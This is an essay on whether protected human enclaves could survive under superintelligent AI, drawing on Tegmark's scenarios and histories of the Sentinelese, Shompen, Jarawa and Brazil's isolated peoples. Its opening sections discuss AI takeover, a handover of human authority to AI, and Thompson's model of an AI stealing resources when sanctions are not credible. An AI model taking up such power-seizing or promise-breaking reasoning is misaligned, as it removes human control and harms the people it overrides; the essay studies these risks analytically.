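# Could protected human enclaves survive alongside vastly more powerful AI systems?

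## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A protected human enclave is a territory or community where people would keep running their own affairs after AI systems had come to hold most of the power on Earth. The idea assumes that superintelligence exists, meaning an AI system or population of systems far more capable than humans at almost every task, and that it would tolerate the enclave for a long time. No such enclave has existed, but many communities have lived under a far stronger society's promise to leave them alone, and some still do. They include isolated peoples in the Amazon and the Andaman Islands, Native American nations with treaties, and religious communities that refuse much of modern technology. Their experience is the closest available evidence on whether a human enclave could last.

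*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes a pessimistic view of that experience, saying that strong imbalances of power between human groups have generally turned out badly for the weaker group. The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and anyone hoping for an enclave needs to understand them.

The question became a public dispute in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also reported that Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken out against any such handover. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, but Axios stood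 by its report. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei also distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car.

Enclaves matter most to people who expect a handover whether or not they want one. In a lecture covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that people in the field share an intuition that this outcome is inevitable, though they do not agree that it is good. He urged the audience to reject that intuition. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quoted an employee of a large AI laboratory who saw no alternative to permanent rule by an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, but thought this much better than everyone dying.

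### Tegmark's two scenarios

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) described twelve possible outcomes of the race to build human-level AI. One of them, the "libertarian utopia", includes something very close to a protected enclave. It divides Earth into machine zones, which are full of factories and computing centres and have no biological life; mixed zones, where humans, robots and hybrids live together; and human-only zones. The human-only zones exclude technologically enhanced organisms and all machines with general intelligence at or above the human level. Life there is similar to life today, except that poverty is mostly gone and most of today's diseases can be cured. Only a small fraction of humans choose to live there, and they have a limited understanding of what the minds in the other zones are doing.

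The arrangement depends on property law. The many competing AIs have agreed on a government whose only rule is to protect the private property of all intelligent beings, including humans. Early on, groups of people banded together and banned the sale of property in their zones to non-humans. The AIs are richer relative to these people than Bill Gates is relative to a homeless beggar, but this does the humans no material harm because the two economies barely interact.

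Tegmark supports this last point with a comparison to the Amish and "various technology-relinquishing native tribes", who he writes live at least as well as they did in old times. This passing remark concerns only material comfort. A people can be as well fed as its great-grandparents were and still have lost most of its land, or have no say in the laws that bind it.

The scenario's economics also has a weakness. Tegmark's machines can ignore the human-only zones because they need nothing that humans sell, except that in the mixed zones they buy human-owned land at astronomical prices. They would therefore have reason to want the land in the human-only zones too. Tegmark acknowledges this and describes how the zones might shrink without theft. The AIs could entice residents to campaign for lifting the ban on land sales, and even a committed opponent of technology might sell a plot to save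 an ill child. Falling birthrates alone could end the human population within a few millennia. He also doubts that AIs with no use for humans would keep respecting human property.

In the "zookeeper" scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans alive because doing so takes almost none of its resources. It may keep them as entertaining curiosities, as people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. Tegmark points out that zoos put the pleasure of humans before that of pandas, and expects a human zoo to put the AI's pleasure before that of humans. He also describes how good intentions could lead to a similar outcome. Designers instruct a friendly AI to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy, so it confines them to a "happiness factory" with virtual reality and recreational drugs, and uses the rest of the planet for something else. Mills quotes Elon Musk's description of humans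 under superintelligence as "like pet Labradors". Pets and zoo animals can live long and comfortable lives, but they don't decide how they live.

### Four measures of autonomy

Autonomy is a community's ability to decide how it lives. Judging it requires asking whether the community survives, keeps its territory and rules itself, and whether its members are free to leave. These questions need separate answers because a community can do well on one and badly on another.

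In the zookeeper scenario, humans survive but do not govern themselves. Tegmark's remark about birthrates implies that humans could also keep their territory but die out over generations, even if no one ever crossed the boundary of the human-only zone and all its property deeds remained valid.

Freedom to leave can exist without self-rule, as in another of Tegmark's scenarios, the "benevolent dictator". In this scenario, a single AI has divided Earth into sectors devoted to art, religion, traditional farming and so on. People may move between sectors, and the AI teaches every child at school that they can. A person who breaks a sector's local rules can accept banishment instead of punishment. But the AI makes the rules that apply everywhere, limits how many children people have and carries out every punishment, so residents do not govern the sectors they choose to live in.

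Conversely, a community can govern itself while its members have only a formal freedom to leave. A religious colony, for example, might hold all its property in common and write its own laws without interference. A member who left would take no land, no savings and perhaps no schooling that an employer would recognise.

These measures can also conflict. In the benevolent dictatorship, many parents worry that their children will choose to move to other sectors, and over time more and more people move to the sectors that offer any experience they want. Making it easy to leave protects individuals but may empty the enclave, while making it hard keeps the community together but harms those who would rather go. Any claim that an enclave "survived" therefore needs to state what survived and for whom.

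### Protectors and intruders

The protector is the stronger power that has promised to leave the enclave alone and to keep others out. An intruder is anyone else who enters the enclave or takes from it. The protector can break either part of its promise. A parliament breaks the first part if it redraws an enclave's boundary to make room for a dam. A government breaks the second if it respects the boundary but never sends a patrol while gold miners work the rivers.

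A protector can honour the first half by doing nothing, though it gives up whatever it might have gained from the land. The second half takes money, staff and attention every year, even when the government has other priorities. Intruders can also do harm without meaning to. An isolated people is an Indigenous people or group that avoids lasting contact with outsiders, and a friendly missionary with influenza may be more dangerous to them than a hostile logger. The no-contact principle therefore forbids outsiders to start contact and requires the state to prevent others from doing so. Demarcation, the official fixing of a territory's boundaries, also serves mainly to keep intruders out, since it gives the police a line to enforce. An exemption instead restrains the protector, by freeing a community from a duty that binds everyone else, such as schooling or military service.

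Some cases are borderline. When a state permits a logging company to enter a protected enclave, the company does the cutting, but the state has broken its promise to protect the enclave.

The remedies for the two dangers conflict. An enclave needs a strong protector against intruders, but a protector strong enough to keep everyone out is also strong enough to take the land. The term power asymmetry describes this situation, a gap in power so wide that the weaker side could not prevent its own conquest by force. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would keep the gap narrow, whereas an enclave is a way of living with a wide one.

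In the libertarian utopia, the AIs that agreed to respect property are jointly the protector, and a single AI that breaks the agreement would be an intruder. Tegmark asks why the balance among them should hold for millennia when the smartest might take over. If the smartest AI did take over, the intruder would become the protector, but it would not be bound by any promise of its own.

### The commitment problem

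A community that accepts protection has to trust a promise that the stronger side will later be able to break, and may be tempted to. This is the commitment problem. It can arise even when the protector is sincere in making the promise, because what it stands to gain from breaking it may change afterwards.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that taking the enclave's land is worth 1 to the protector today, and that breaking the promise would cost it 10 in lost trade, reputation or penalties. The promise looks very safe. Now let the land's value double every five years while the cost of breaking the promise stays at 10. The value reaches 8 after fifteen years and 16 after twenty, and it passes 10 after about 17. From then on the promise no longer pays. If the value doubles every year instead, the same point arrives after a little over three years. The general formula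 is

*t* = *T* × log₂(*C* / *V*),

where *T* is the doubling time, *C* the cost of breaking the promise and *V* the land's value at the start. With *C* / *V* = 10 the logarithm is about 3.32.

Raising the penalty for breaking the promise tenfold, to 100, only doubles how long the promise lasts, to about 33 years in the slow case and under seven in the fast one. The penalty may also shrink as the protector grows stronger. If the original penalty of 10 halves every five years while the land's value doubles every five, breaking the promise becomes worthwhile after little more than eight years. A penalty protects the enclave indefinitely only if it grows at least as fast as the land's value.

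Both sides can make this calculation from the start. An enclave that foresees the crossing point has reason to distrust the promise long before anyone breaks it, and a more solemn promise won't remove that distrust. The calculation is too simple to describe real governments, which also keep promises because of law, habit or shame, and break them through neglect even when they gain nothing by it.

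Somebody must also be willing to impose the penalty. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models this as a short game. An AI that gives no weight to human welfare wants zinc, which humans own. It moves first, either buying the zinc or stealing it. If it steals, the humans can let the theft stand or pay for sanctions such as fines, cuts to its electricity or loss of internet access. The AI likes unpunished theft best, then trade, then punished theft. The humans would prefer trade, but after a theft they will punish the AI only if the sanctions cost them less than the loss they have suffered. The game is solved backwards from that last choice. If the AI can see that punishment would cost the humans more than the zinc is worth to them, it steals, however severe the threatened penalty.

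Thompson then weakens the human side step by step and concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when humans cannot impose credible sanctions, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is short-sighted. Thompson deliberately leaves out of the model any third party strong enough to enforce a bargain. Some historical enclaves, such as that of the Guna of Panama, have had one. Such a party is an outside guarantor, meaning someone other than the protector and the enclave who can punish the protector for breaking its promise, so the enclave no longer has to do so itself.

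### The choice of cases

Eight cases supply the historical evidence. Four concern Indigenous peoples whose protection rests on keeping outsiders away or on title to land: the Sentinelese and their neighbours in India's Andaman Islands, the isolated peoples of Brazil, the Yanomami, and the peoples living beside oil fields and logging concessions in Ecuador and Peru. Two concern agreements between governments and Indigenous nations, in the United States and in Panama. The last two concern the Amish and the Mennonites, Christian communities that obtained exemptions or charters from the states they lived in. In every case, the more powerful side made a formal promise, in a law, treaty or charter, that it then had decades to keep or break. Among cases of this kind, the selection favours variety in what the protection rested on, so that different safeguards can be compared. All these peoples are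 living today, with their own politics and disputes, and their lives are not experiments about AI.

The selection is far from random, and its main bias is to overstate how often communities survive, because those that vanished early leave sparse records. Suppose a hundred communities are promised protection, and within a generation eighty perish and twenty survive. If all twenty survivors have written histories but only five of the lost communities do, a historian will find twenty-five histories, twenty of them about communities that survived. The survival rate will appear to be four in five when it is actually one in five.

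A community may be missing from the records because it was destroyed or because it successfully avoided outsiders. Communities that survive are much more likely to be found later, for example in an aerial photograph or at a riverbank. The eight cases were chosen partly because they are well documented, so they give no usable estimate of how often enclaves last. They are better suited to comparing why one boundary held and another failed. The missing cases limit that comparison too, because a safeguard that all the known survivors had may have been just as common among the communities that disappeared.

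## North Sentinel Island and its neighbours in the Andamans

The Andaman and Nicobar Islands lie in the Bay of Bengal, southeast of the Indian mainland. India protects six Indigenous peoples there under a single law, and they have fared very differently. The Sentinelese, an isolated people who may number fifty or a hundred, still hold all of North Sentinel Island. The island is about 60 square kilometres of forest, two hours by boat from the capital, Port Blair (now officially Sri Vijaya Puram). The Great Andamanese, who once lived across most of the main islands, now number a few dozen. Because the same state and the same law now protect all six peoples, they can be compared more closely than peoples in different countries.

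### The 1956 regulation

The *Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation, 1956* covers the Great Andamanese, Jarawa, Onge, Sentinelese, Nicobarese and Shompen. The Chief Commissioner, who then ran the islands for the central government, could declare a reserve in any area inhabited mainly by these peoples and bar outsiders from entering without a pass. Outsiders also needed his permission to acquire land or trade there. His officers could arrest trespassers without a warrant, and the courts could imprison them for up to a year or fine them up to 1,000 rupees.

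These rules place few limits on the protector, though they restrain intruders. The Chief Commissioner could change a reserve's limits by publishing a notice, and his ruling on whether a place lay inside them was final. He could also allot unoccupied reserve land to outsiders if he thought this was in the public interest. The regulation gave the six peoples no say in any of these decisions. In April 1957 the Chief Commissioner used it to reserve all of North Sentinel and, in the same notice, all of Great Nicobar, about 500 kilometres to the south.

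Later governments raised the penalties. Since July 2012, photographing the protected peoples or poaching in a reserve has carried three years in prison, and supplying those peoples with alcohol or explosives has carried seven, according to a minister's reply to parliament, the Lok Sabha's *Buffer Zone* (2012). The North Sentinel reserve also includes the sea up to five kilometres from the high-water mark, as another minister told parliament in a reply covered in NDTV's *1 Confrontational Incident Reported With Sentinelese In 10 Years*. The island is seven or eight kilometres across, so the reserve includes more than 200 square kilometres of water.

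Coast Guard ships and aircraft and Marine Police boats patrol this zone, but not continuously. The islands' police chief, HGS Dhaliwal, said in Tuoi Tre News' *Encroaching world threatens India's last 'uncontacted' tribe* (2026) that poachers had come within the five kilometres despite surprise patrols. Police arrested two fishermen there in February 2026.

### Visitors to North Sentinel

Outsiders first recorded people on North Sentinel in 1771, when the crew of a passing East India Company ship saw lights. In the best-known colonial landing, in 1880, the British officer Maurice Vidal Portman searched the island with an armed party and took an elderly couple and four children to Port Blair. The captives soon fell ill, and both adults died. Portman sent the children back with presents, and they may have carried an infection to the island.

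Indian officials began bringing gifts in 1967. T. N. Pandit, an anthropologist on the first of these trips, told Down To Earth that he went ashore with scientists, armed police and naval men, and walked about a kilometre into the forest. The islanders hid and watched. The visitors found a camp of eighteen huts, with fires burning and fish being smoked. Pandit remembered no resentment in that account, but he told Malay Mail (2017) that the islanders had picked up their bows and could not have been happy.

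The trips went on for almost thirty years with mixed results. According to Atlas & Boots' *North Sentinel Island*, islanders shot arrows at a film crew in 1974. In January 1991 the anthropologist Madhumala Chattopadhyay joined a friendlier expedition. She told National Geographic that she and her parents first had to agree in writing not to claim compensation if she were injured or killed. A photograph from that year shows Pandit handing coconuts to the islanders.

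Despite this success, the government ended the contact expeditions after 1996, M. Sasikumar of the Anthropological Survey of India, a government body, told The Hindu. According to SAPIENS's *North Sentinel Island and the Right to Be Left Alone*, it stopped because contact risked starting an epidemic. The expeditions may not have ended completely then, since Anstice Justin, another government anthropologist, took part in missions to the island until 2004. Nobody knows what the Sentinelese thought of the gifts, or what they thought when the gifts stopped.

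After the tsunami of December 2004, the Coast Guard sent a helicopter to look for survivors on North Sentinel Island, and an islander aimed an arrow at it. The state then left the Sentinelese on their land and gave them far less help than the Nicobarese villagers on Great Nicobar, whom it moved into relief camps. The villagers' chief, Barnabas Manju, told a reporter in 2026 that officials had promised to help them go home and never did. His people now work on building sites and buy the fish and coconuts they used to gather.

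In 2006 two fishermen drifted into the island's waters and the Sentinelese killed them. Armed islanders then confronted the helicopter that came for the bodies. The government prosecuted no one for the killings. In 2014, after fishermen reported a forest fire, officials surveyed the island from the air and then by boat without landing. They saw sixteen healthy people on the shore, including three small children. Officials now watch from a distance and do not intervene, an approach they call "eyes-on and hands-off".

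In June 2018 the home ministry dropped a permit requirement for foreigners on 29 islands to encourage tourism. The list included North Sentinel, which surprised even the tour operators who had lobbied for the change, NDTV found. The mistake did not legally open the island, because visitors to tribal reserves still needed separate approval, according to Andaman Sheekha, a local newspaper. But it showed that the ministry was not paying much attention.

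That November, John Allen Chau, a 26-year-old American missionary, paid fishermen to take him past the patrols. The Sentinelese warned him off, and when he came back they killed him with arrows. Police arrested the fishermen but no islander. They also looked for a way to recover the body. Scientific American's *The American Killed by Asian Islanders Hoped to Save Their Souls* described this effort as a threat to the islanders' survival, and Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples' rights, urged the police to leave the body there. They never recovered it. Deccan Herald reported that the National Commission for Scheduled Tribes, a state watchdog, asked the government to restore the permits on six islands and close the airspace over North Sentinel to civil aircraft.

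The next known landing ended without violence. On 29 March 2025 Mykhailo Polyakov, a 24-year-old American YouTuber, crossed to the island in an inflatable boat. He failed to meet anyone, left a can of Diet Coke and a coconut, filmed the beach and took some sand, according to The Star's *North Sentinel Island trespasser remains in custody* (2025). IBTimes UK reported that a fisherman spotted him on his way back. Police arrested him two days after the landing and found that he had tried to reach the island before.

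Polyakov faced up to five years in prison. He pleaded guilty, served 25 days and paid a fine of 15,000 rupees, about $161. The Wave Andaman's *US YouTuber leaves Andaman after serving sentence* dates his departure to 22 April, more than a year after the landing. He published his video a month later. The year's delay may have been a harsher penalty than the sentence, but anyone planning the same trip can see that he still got the footage he came for.

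### How many Sentinelese there are

Nobody knows how many people live on North Sentinel Island. The 2011 census recorded 15, twelve men and three women, and the government now uses 50. Pandit calls the census figures arbitrary and puts the population at 80 to 100, which he admits is also a guess. He reasons that the 18 huts seen in 1967 implied at least 50 to 60 people, and that an island of that size, with the sea around it, could feed about 100. The first estimate relies on a single camp seen almost sixty years ago, and the second is of how many people the island could support, which may be quite different from its actual population.

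Officials preparing India's 2027 census are considering using thermal imaging to count the Sentinelese from a distance, according to Editorji's *Census 2027*. Until such a method works, an epidemic could kill half the islanders without anyone outside noticing. Saying that the Sentinelese have survived therefore means only that some of them are alive and still defend their shore.

The evidence is better on two of the other measures of autonomy. The Sentinelese hold their whole island, and no outside authority makes rules for life on it. Their freedom to leave is harder to judge. The law does not stop an islander from paddling away, but no outsider is known to speak their language, and anyone who left might catch a fatal infection from the first people they met.

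### The Great Andamanese, the Onge and the Jarawa

Contact with outsiders sharply reduced the populations of the other Andaman peoples. When the British founded a penal settlement at Port Blair in 1858, they estimated the Indigenous population of the Andamans at about 5,000. Pandit puts it at about 700 today, a fall of 86 percent. The Great Andamanese, who lived nearest to the settlement, suffered most. They may have numbered 3,500 before colonisation, and Pandit gives a figure of 57, many of them of mixed descent. Measles and syphilis killed thousands. Among the Cari, one of the ten Great Andamanese peoples, census officials counted 39 people in 1901 and nine in 1931. In 1949 the authorities moved the surviving Great Andamanese to a small island reservation.

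This shows what could happen when a much stronger society settled among these peoples without a binding promise to keep away. Most of it took place before the 1956 regulation, so it can't count as a failure of that law.

The Onge of Little Andaman also tried to drive outsiders off by force. In 1867 they killed eight sailors, and a British punitive expedition then killed seventy Onge, about a tenth of the population, according to Minority Rights Group. Relations became friendly in 1887, but disease followed. The Onge numbered 670 in 1901, 250 in 1930 and about 100 in 2006.

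The Jarawa, who live on the main islands, have had a reserve since 1957 and resisted outsiders for decades. The state posted an armed force, the Bush Police, along the edge of their land and recorded casualties on both sides. Groups bringing gifts met peacefully with some Jarawa from 1974, but general hostility lasted until about 1997.

By then the Andaman Trunk Road ran through the reserve, linking Port Blair with settlements further north. In May 2002 India's Supreme Court ordered the administration to close that stretch, but it kept the road open and sent vehicles through in escorted convoys. Ten years later, two British newspapers released film of Jarawa women dancing for tourists in return for food and money. The cabinet responded within five months by approving the tougher penalties of 2012 and a buffer zone around the reserve, The Hindu reported.

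The Supreme Court enforced that kind of zone strictly against business. In July 2012, in an order reproduced by LatestLaws, it held that an earlier ban on commercial and tourist activity near the reserve was unconditional. IBTimes UK's *Controversial Tourist Resort Banned For Operating in Jarawa Tribe Buffer Zone* reports that a resort company outside the reserve had to leave while the road inside it stayed open. The court had ordered the road closed eleven years before, but in March 2013, according to Andaman Sheekha, it directed that traffic should continue under careful regulation for settlers, officials, traders and "other visitors". Thousands of settlers depended on the road, so closing it would have met more opposition than closing a resort.

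The road also changed how the Jarawa live. Pandit describes settlers taking their honey, crab and fish in exchange for biscuits, and says that some Jarawa have learned to smoke and drink. Yet their recorded population grew from 240 in the 2001 census to 514 in a government figure from 2019, though some of the increase may come from better counting. The Jarawa population clearly has not collapsed as that of the Great Andamanese did, but the Jarawa have been less successful at keeping control of their territory.

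The same 2019 reply to parliament listed nineteen confrontations with the Jarawa in ten years and only one with the Sentinelese. The Jarawa are about ten times as numerous, according to official figures, and have a highway and settlers on their land, so outsiders run into them far more often. The count for the Sentinelese is low mostly because outsiders rarely go to North Sentinel.

### The Shompen and the Great Nicobar project

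About a hundred Shompen, most of whom avoid outsiders, live in the rainforest of Great Nicobar. The census count fell from 223 in 1981 to 131 in 1991, a drop The Morning links to a gastroenteritis epidemic. Shompen who have met outsiders often isolate themselves in special houses when they return.

The reserve declared in 1957 covered all of Great Nicobar, but from the 1970s the government brought in hundreds of settlers from the mainland. The government now plans to build a container port, a civilian and military airport, a power plant and a new town. The project will cover 166 square kilometres, about 16 percent of the island, and half of that area overlaps with tribal reserves, according to Al Jazeera's *Is the Great Nicobar Island India’s Hormuz-like chokepoint against China?*. The plan would add 350,000 people to the island's population of around 9,000 over thirty years, or about 3,500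 for every Shompen. In February 2024, 39 genocide scholars wrote to India's president that the project would be "a death sentence for the Shompen".

The Express Tribune's *India's strategic $9b megaport plan for pristine island* (2026) reported in May that bulldozers were already clearing forest for the project. The environment minister has said that the project poses no threat to the island's tribal groups. Vishvajit Pandya, an anthropologist who met Shompen during an official study in 2019, says in NPR's *It's one of the world's most isolated islands. Here come the bulldozers* that the project maps include areas where they are known to live. The government's own environmental assessment proposed barbed wire around those areas to keep outsiders and Shompen apart. A fence might reduce the risk of infection, but it would also confine hunter-gatherers who move through the forest for food.

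The Shompen could not have consented to the project, because the state forbids most contact with them. Officials did ask the Nicobarese for consent. Manju says that officials brought him a consent letter and told him to sign it without giving him time to read it, and that he later found that part of the port was planned on his people's ancestral land. In October 2026 Manish Chandi, a scholar who has worked with the islands' peoples for decades, was still objecting that the project overlapped with Shompen homes and foraging grounds without their consent, according to Mongabay's *India’s isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026).

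The government's reasons are partly commercial. It expects Indian ports to save $200–220 million a year on cargo that now changes ships abroad. At that rate, the savings alone would take more than forty years to cover the project's $9 billion cost. The ruling party finds the strategic case stronger and presents the project as a way to counter China near the Strait of Malacca, one of the world's busiest shipping routes. Abhijit Singh, a former naval officer, doubts both arguments, since India already has military bases in the region and the port would be more than 700 miles from the mainland. Even if he is right, the government has a reason to take the land as long as it believes the land is valuable.

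### Why North Sentinel has fared better

Comparing Great Nicobar with North Sentinel comes close to testing how much the law achieves on its own. One official reserved both islands in the same notice, under the same regulation. North Sentinel remains closed, but the government is building a port on Great Nicobar. The law did not stop the state from doing what it wanted there, or in the Jarawa reserve, where neither the reserve's legal status nor a Supreme Court order closed the road.

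The government has never wanted much from North Sentinel. Pandit observed that the island has no gold, silver, oil or gas and no strategic use, and this seems to be the main reason the government has kept its promise there. Great Nicobar also looked remote and unprofitable in 1957. The commitment problem arose when container shipping and the rivalry with China made that island more valuable, while the Shompen remained easy to override.

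North Sentinel still has value to some outsiders. Chandi notes that trawlers and poachers enter the islands' coastal buffer zones for sharks, lobsters and turtles, which the island communities need for food. The Sentinelese have also become famous for refusing visitors, and this draws people like Chau and Polyakov, who don't come for the island's resources. Justin fears such publicity-seekers will become harder to stop, and thinks that carefully regulated meetings could at least warn the islanders about them.

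The islanders' own violence has probably done more than the patrols to keep out people in small boats. The patrols missed Chau and Polyakov on their way in. BirdLife International's *North and South Sentinel* credits the islanders with having "successfully deterred outsiders", and the forest is still largely intact. But arrows would not stop a government. The armed party of 1967 walked a kilometre inland unopposed. The Onge and the Jarawa also fought outsiders, and the Onge lost seventy people in a single reprisal.

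The Sentinelese can defend themselves with so few consequences because India, as a matter of policy, chooses not to retaliate. The 1956 regulation contains no clause excusing an islander who kills a trespasser.

The law still matters because it keeps hotels, tour boats and settlers off North Sentinel and gives the police grounds to arrest people who try to land. Without it, the land's low value might not have protected the islanders, because a few regular tour boats could bring measles as easily as a port could. The reef around the island and the lack of settlers next door also help protect them, whereas the Jarawa share a land boundary with farms and villages.

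Any ranking of these causes is a judgement, because the evidence comes from a handful of peoples with different histories. The state probably stayed out mainly because the land had little value, while the islanders' arrows were the main deterrent to individuals. The law helped keep both out, but it would give the Sentinelese little protection if the government found a use for their island.

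## Brazil's policy of leaving isolated peoples alone

A reef and open sea surround North Sentinel, but Brazil's isolated peoples live in forests that loggers, ranchers, miners and missionaries can reach by river or road. Brazil also has far more isolated groups. *Brasil tem 115 registros de povos indígenas isolados* (Oliveira, 2026) reports that FUNAI, the federal agency for Indigenous peoples, holds 115 records of such groups and has confirmed 29. Since 1987 FUNAI has tried to protect these groups' land without meeting them. Before that it sought them out, and the agents who had made the contacts pressed it to stop.

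### From attraction to no contact

Brazil set up its first Indigenous agency in 1910 and replaced it with FUNAI in 1967. Both used a method officials called attraction. A team built a camp near an isolated group's trails, planted a garden and hung machetes, axes and pots from a line between trees. If people took the gifts, the team put out more until, after months or years, the two sides met. The government usually wanted the people out of the way of a road or a ranch, and it expected them to settle around a government post and gradually become ordinary Brazilians.

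The Panará of central Brazil met a contact team in 1973, while the army was building a highway through their land. Two years later, only 79 of several hundred were still alive, and the government flew them to a reserve that belonged to other peoples.

Sydney Possuelo had led several missions as one of FUNAI's *sertanistas*, field agents who specialised in first contacts. He concluded that contact was disastrous for isolated peoples, however kindly the team behaved, because it brought disease and left survivors dependent on outsiders for food and medicine. In June 1987 he brought the sertanistas together in Brasília, and they asked FUNAI to change its policy. The agency adopted the no-contact principle that year, allowing contact only when a group was in serious danger, and Possuelo took charge of a new unit for isolated peoples. Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy* also attributes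 the change to the deaths that contact missions had caused. In 1988 a new constitution recognised Indigenous peoples' rights to the lands they traditionally occupy and made the federal government responsible for demarcating and protecting them.

### How many people died after contact

*Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) has the fullest count of these epidemics. It covers 117 epidemics found in ethnographic records, which killed more than 11,000 people in 59 Indigenous societies between 1875 and 2008. For each epidemic, it records the population beforehand, the number of deaths and the time since the society's first lasting peaceful contact. In the median epidemic, 32 people out of 180 died within a year. The average death rate was 25 percent a year and the highest was 97 percent. Measles, influenza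 and malaria accounted for three-quarters of the epidemics.

These infections kill so many people partly because nobody has been exposed to them in childhood. Adults and children fall ill together, so there is no one to fetch food or look after the young. Genetic differences may add to the danger, but the evidence for this is weak. Epidemics also recurred every seven years on average. Three epidemics at the average death rate would leave 42 of every 100 people alive, not counting births.

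Death rates fell over time. Walker and colleagues fitted this equation to the records:

ln *m* = −1.422 − 0.031*c* − 0.016(*y* − 1963),

where *m* is the share of the population dying per year, *c* the number of years since contact and *y* the year of the epidemic. For a first contact in 1963 it gives a death rate of 24 percent, and for one in 2015 about 10 percent. The rate halves with every 22 years that a society has been in contact and, separately, with every 43 years on the calendar.

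The estimate for 2015 rests on little recent data. Only four of the epidemics came after 2000, and two of those were hepatitis, which seldom kills. The records also have gaps that bias the results in opposite directions. They omit contacts that caused no epidemic, which makes contact look deadlier than it was. But some peoples died before anyone recorded their numbers, and the analysis excludes several deadly missionary contacts for lack of documentation.

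Kim Hill, one of the three authors, was present soon after several first contacts in Peru and Paraguay, and his experience suggests that medical care explains much of the difference in how many people died. When outsiders met a band of 25 Northern Ache in Paraguay in 1978, missionaries and anthropologists injected antibiotics and fed the sick, and one person died. Among 35 Ache at Puerto Barra, where a missionary family arrived in 1979 and stayed, no one died from contact. The Yora of Peru also had good care from missionaries for up to six months. Then the missionaries went on leave, and dozens of people died within weeks.

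### Protecting people without meeting them

A record usually begins when a hunter, a rubber tapper or an Indigenous neighbour reports a sighting. FUNAI's field teams then look for footprints, broken branches, abandoned shelters and trees cut open for honey. They map and photograph what they find, then leave. Satellite images help locate villages that clear gardens, but they show almost nothing of hunter-gatherers who live under the trees. Of FUNAI's 115 records, 86 are still under study, and in the meantime anyone who wants the land can argue that nobody lives there.

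Full demarcation takes years, so FUNAI can first issue a temporary land-restriction order, which closes an area to outsiders. The order expires on a fixed date, and people who want the land can lobby against its renewal. FUNAI used to renew these orders for two or three years at a time. Under President Jair Bolsonaro, who took office in 2019 and opposed new demarcations, it renewed the Piripkura and Ituna-Itatá orders for only six months.

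Some groups do not even get a temporary order. At Itapiranga, in the state of Amazonas, local people have seen isolated people in the forest. Apel (2026) warned in September, in *Cimi e CPT lançam documentário “Isolados*, that without a temporary order the government could arrive too late.

FUNAI's regional teams guard closed areas from posts on the access routes, often at a river mouth, where staff can stop boats. The posts also serve as health cordons, since staff can turn back people who are ill. There are contingency plans for when a group walks out of the forest. FUNAI does not give isolated groups aid, because delivering it would mean contact.

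The land has uneven legal protection. *Cercos e Resistência*, a study cited by Oliveira, found records of isolated groups in 86 areas. Fifty-four were Indigenous territories, of which 44 had final approval and five had only a temporary order. Another 24 were nature reserves, and eight had no protection.

### The Javari Valley

The Javari Valley, on the border with Peru, has more confirmed isolated groups than any other part of Brazil. The territory covers about 8.5 million hectares, roughly the size of Austria, and is also home to several thousand members of contacted peoples such as the Marubo, Matis and Kanamari. Possuelo's teams drove out loggers in the 1990s and built a guard post where the Itaquaí and Ituí rivers meet, which for a time controlled the main way in.

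It is easy to leave a few posts poorly guarded. Gunmen fired on the post at the Itaquaí and Ituí rivers several times in 2018 and 2019. In September 2019 someone shot and killed Maxciel Pereira dos Santos, who had worked there for FUNAI, in the nearby town of Tabatinga. That same month Bruno Pereira, who ran FUNAI's unit for isolated peoples, helped organise a raid that destroyed dozens of illegal gold-mining barges in the region. FUNAI removed him from the job weeks later. In February 2020 the government replaced him with Ricardo Lopes Dias, a former missionary who had worked in the Javari Valley for an organisation that seeks to convert isolated peoples. The no-contact policy, which was meant to keep such organisations out, was still in force.

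Pereira took unpaid leave and went to work for UNIVAJA, the valley's Indigenous association. He trained Indigenous patrols to use drones, cameras and satellite positioning to record illegal fishing and hunting, a job the state should have been doing. On 5 June 2022, men shot and killed him and Dom Phillips, a British journalist writing a book about saving the Amazon, as they travelled down the Itaquaí by boat. Fishermen confessed, and federal police later accused the alleged head of an illegal fishing network of ordering the murders, which he denies.

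The dependence on individuals goes beyond the Javari. Rieli Franciscato had spent decades protecting isolated groups in the state of Rondônia. In September 2020 he went to check on one that had come close to a settlement, and an arrow from the forest killed him. FUNAI cannot quickly replace such people because it takes years to learn how to read tracks and keep the trust of neighbouring villages, and it has not had the money to train many successors. *ADPF 991* (Pol and Barros), a study of a court case on isolated peoples, describes years of budget cuts and posts without enough staff, transport or radios.

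Federal agencies have since written a joint protection plan for the valley, one of four that the government aimed to produce between 2024 and 2027.

### The last man of the Tanaru territory

In 1996 FUNAI agents in Rondônia found signs of a man living alone in a patch of forest among cattle ranches. They also found the remains of a bulldozed village. Ranchers and their gunmen had apparently killed the rest of his people over the previous decades. FUNAI never learned his name or language. Outsiders called him the Man of the Hole, after the deep pits he dug inside his huts.

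FUNAI, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, tried to contact the "Man of the Hole", the last known member of an isolated people, and he refused. After he wounded an agent with an arrow in 2005, the agency stopped trying and left him tools and seeds instead. It closed about 8,000 hectares to outsiders and monitored his huts and gardens from a distance. He lived there for a quarter of a century, and in August 2022 an agent found him dead in his hammock.

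The policy worked for him. He kept his land, lived as he chose and apparently died a natural death. But the restriction order came after the killings, too late for any form of protection or any medical team to save his people as a people, and they died out with him.

### What the Supreme Court ordered

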